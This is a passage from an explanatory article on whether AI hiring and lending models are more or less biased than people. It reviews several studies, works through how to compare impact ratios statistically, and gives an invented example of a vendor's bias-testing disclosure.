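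In ordinary mortgage lending, the advantage is less consistent. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk. Online lenders had smaller gaps than traditional lenders on some government-insured mortgages, but similar gaps on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies.

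A hiring model's effect on minority applicants can depend on its design. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Li, Raymond and Bergman built résumé screeners from one large company's records. A conventional model, trained to pick applicants like those who had succeeded before, selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the company's recruiters did. Another model, which gave extra credit to kinds of applicants the company knew little about, selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. Both models were better than the recruiters at finding applicants the company would hire. Someone who tested only one of them could have reached the wrong conclusion about algorithms in general.

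In the 2025 study *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned job applicants to an interview with a person or an AI voice agent. Applicants interviewed by the AI were about half as likely to report gender discrimination. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would make fairer ones.

*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Kyra Wilson, Sim and colleagues, casts doubt on the idea that a human reviewer will correct a biased model. In the study, 528 people chose between job candidates, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, they selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Busy recruiters may be less careful about race than participants in an experiment.

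None of these studies supports a general claim that models are more or less biased than people. A fair comparison needs similar applicants, the same job and the same measure of bias. The pymetrics study, for example, can't be compared with the experiment that sent made-up applications to large companies, because the first measured gaps in outcomes and the second measured the effect of an applicant's name.

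A fair comparison also needs plenty of data. Suppose an employer randomly assigns some applicants to its recruiters and others to a model. The recruiters select 50% of group A and 35% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. The model selects 50% and 40%, a ratio of 0.80. If the recruiters and the model each assess 200 people from each group, the difference between the two ratios could easily be due to chance (z is about 0.8). With 2,000 from each group, it would be statistically significant (z is about 2.6). The employer could then say that the model had a smaller gap than its recruiters for this job, but the model would still select group B at only four-fifths of the rate for group A.

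### What a vendor could defend

A defensible claim tells the buyer what the vendor tested and what it found. The vendor of an invented screening tool might publish this:

> Version 4.2 of our model predicts the share of calls that a customer service agent will resolve in the first year. We tested its recommendations for agent jobs at three US call centres from January to June 2026, using the standard cut-off score. The model recommended 1,200 of 2,400 white applicants (50%) and 552 of 1,200 Black applicants (46%). The impact ratio was 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.99. The model recommended 880 of 1,800 men and 872 of 1,800 women, a ratio of 0.99 (0.93 to 1.06). Black women had the lowest selection rate, at 43% (260 of 600), and white women the highest, at 51% (612 of 1,200). The ratio between these groups was 0.85 (0.76 to 0.95), so we cannot rule out a true ratio below 0.8. These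 figures leave out 900 applicants who did not give their race or sex. We had too few applicants from other racial groups to test and no data on disability. The model often gives low scores to suitable people who have been out of work for more than two years. We used adversarial debiasing to reduce differences by race, and the model does not take race as an input. These results do not apply to other jobs, cut-offs or versions, and we will repeat the test by December 2026.

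The buyer can recalculate every ratio from the counts. The interval doesn't include 1, so the gap between Black and white applicants is statistically significant. The vendor could truthfully say that the measured ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but not that the model treats the two groups identically.

Much of this resembles what the FTC already requires of IntelliVision. To support a claim about bias, the company must record the dates, methods and results of its tests, where the images came from and how many people they show. It must also keep any information that contradicts the results. Vendors could publish such details as a "model card", a short summary of how a system works and how its developers tested it. In *The Critical Role of Research in the Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, ACLU data scientist Gerchick explains how the group adapted this format for Aon's hiring tools.

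The line about debiasing may also matter legally. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on state laws that lead companies to alter what their AI models produce, and took comments until 31 July. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, complying with such a law would be no defence under the proposal against a charge of deceiving customers. A vendor that adjusts its model to reduce a disparity and then advertises the results as purely objective could therefore face a complaint about the adjustment, the opposite of the ACLU's complaint.

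If a vendor publishes detailed results, a rejected applicant could use the figure for Black women in a lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to prefer a vague slogan. But a vendor that claims its model is "bias-free" has to defend every reasonable meaning of the word, while one that uses the statement above has to defend only figures it can produce. In an advertisement, the vendor could shorten the statement to "tested for differences by race and sex among 3,600 applicants in 2026" and link to the full results.
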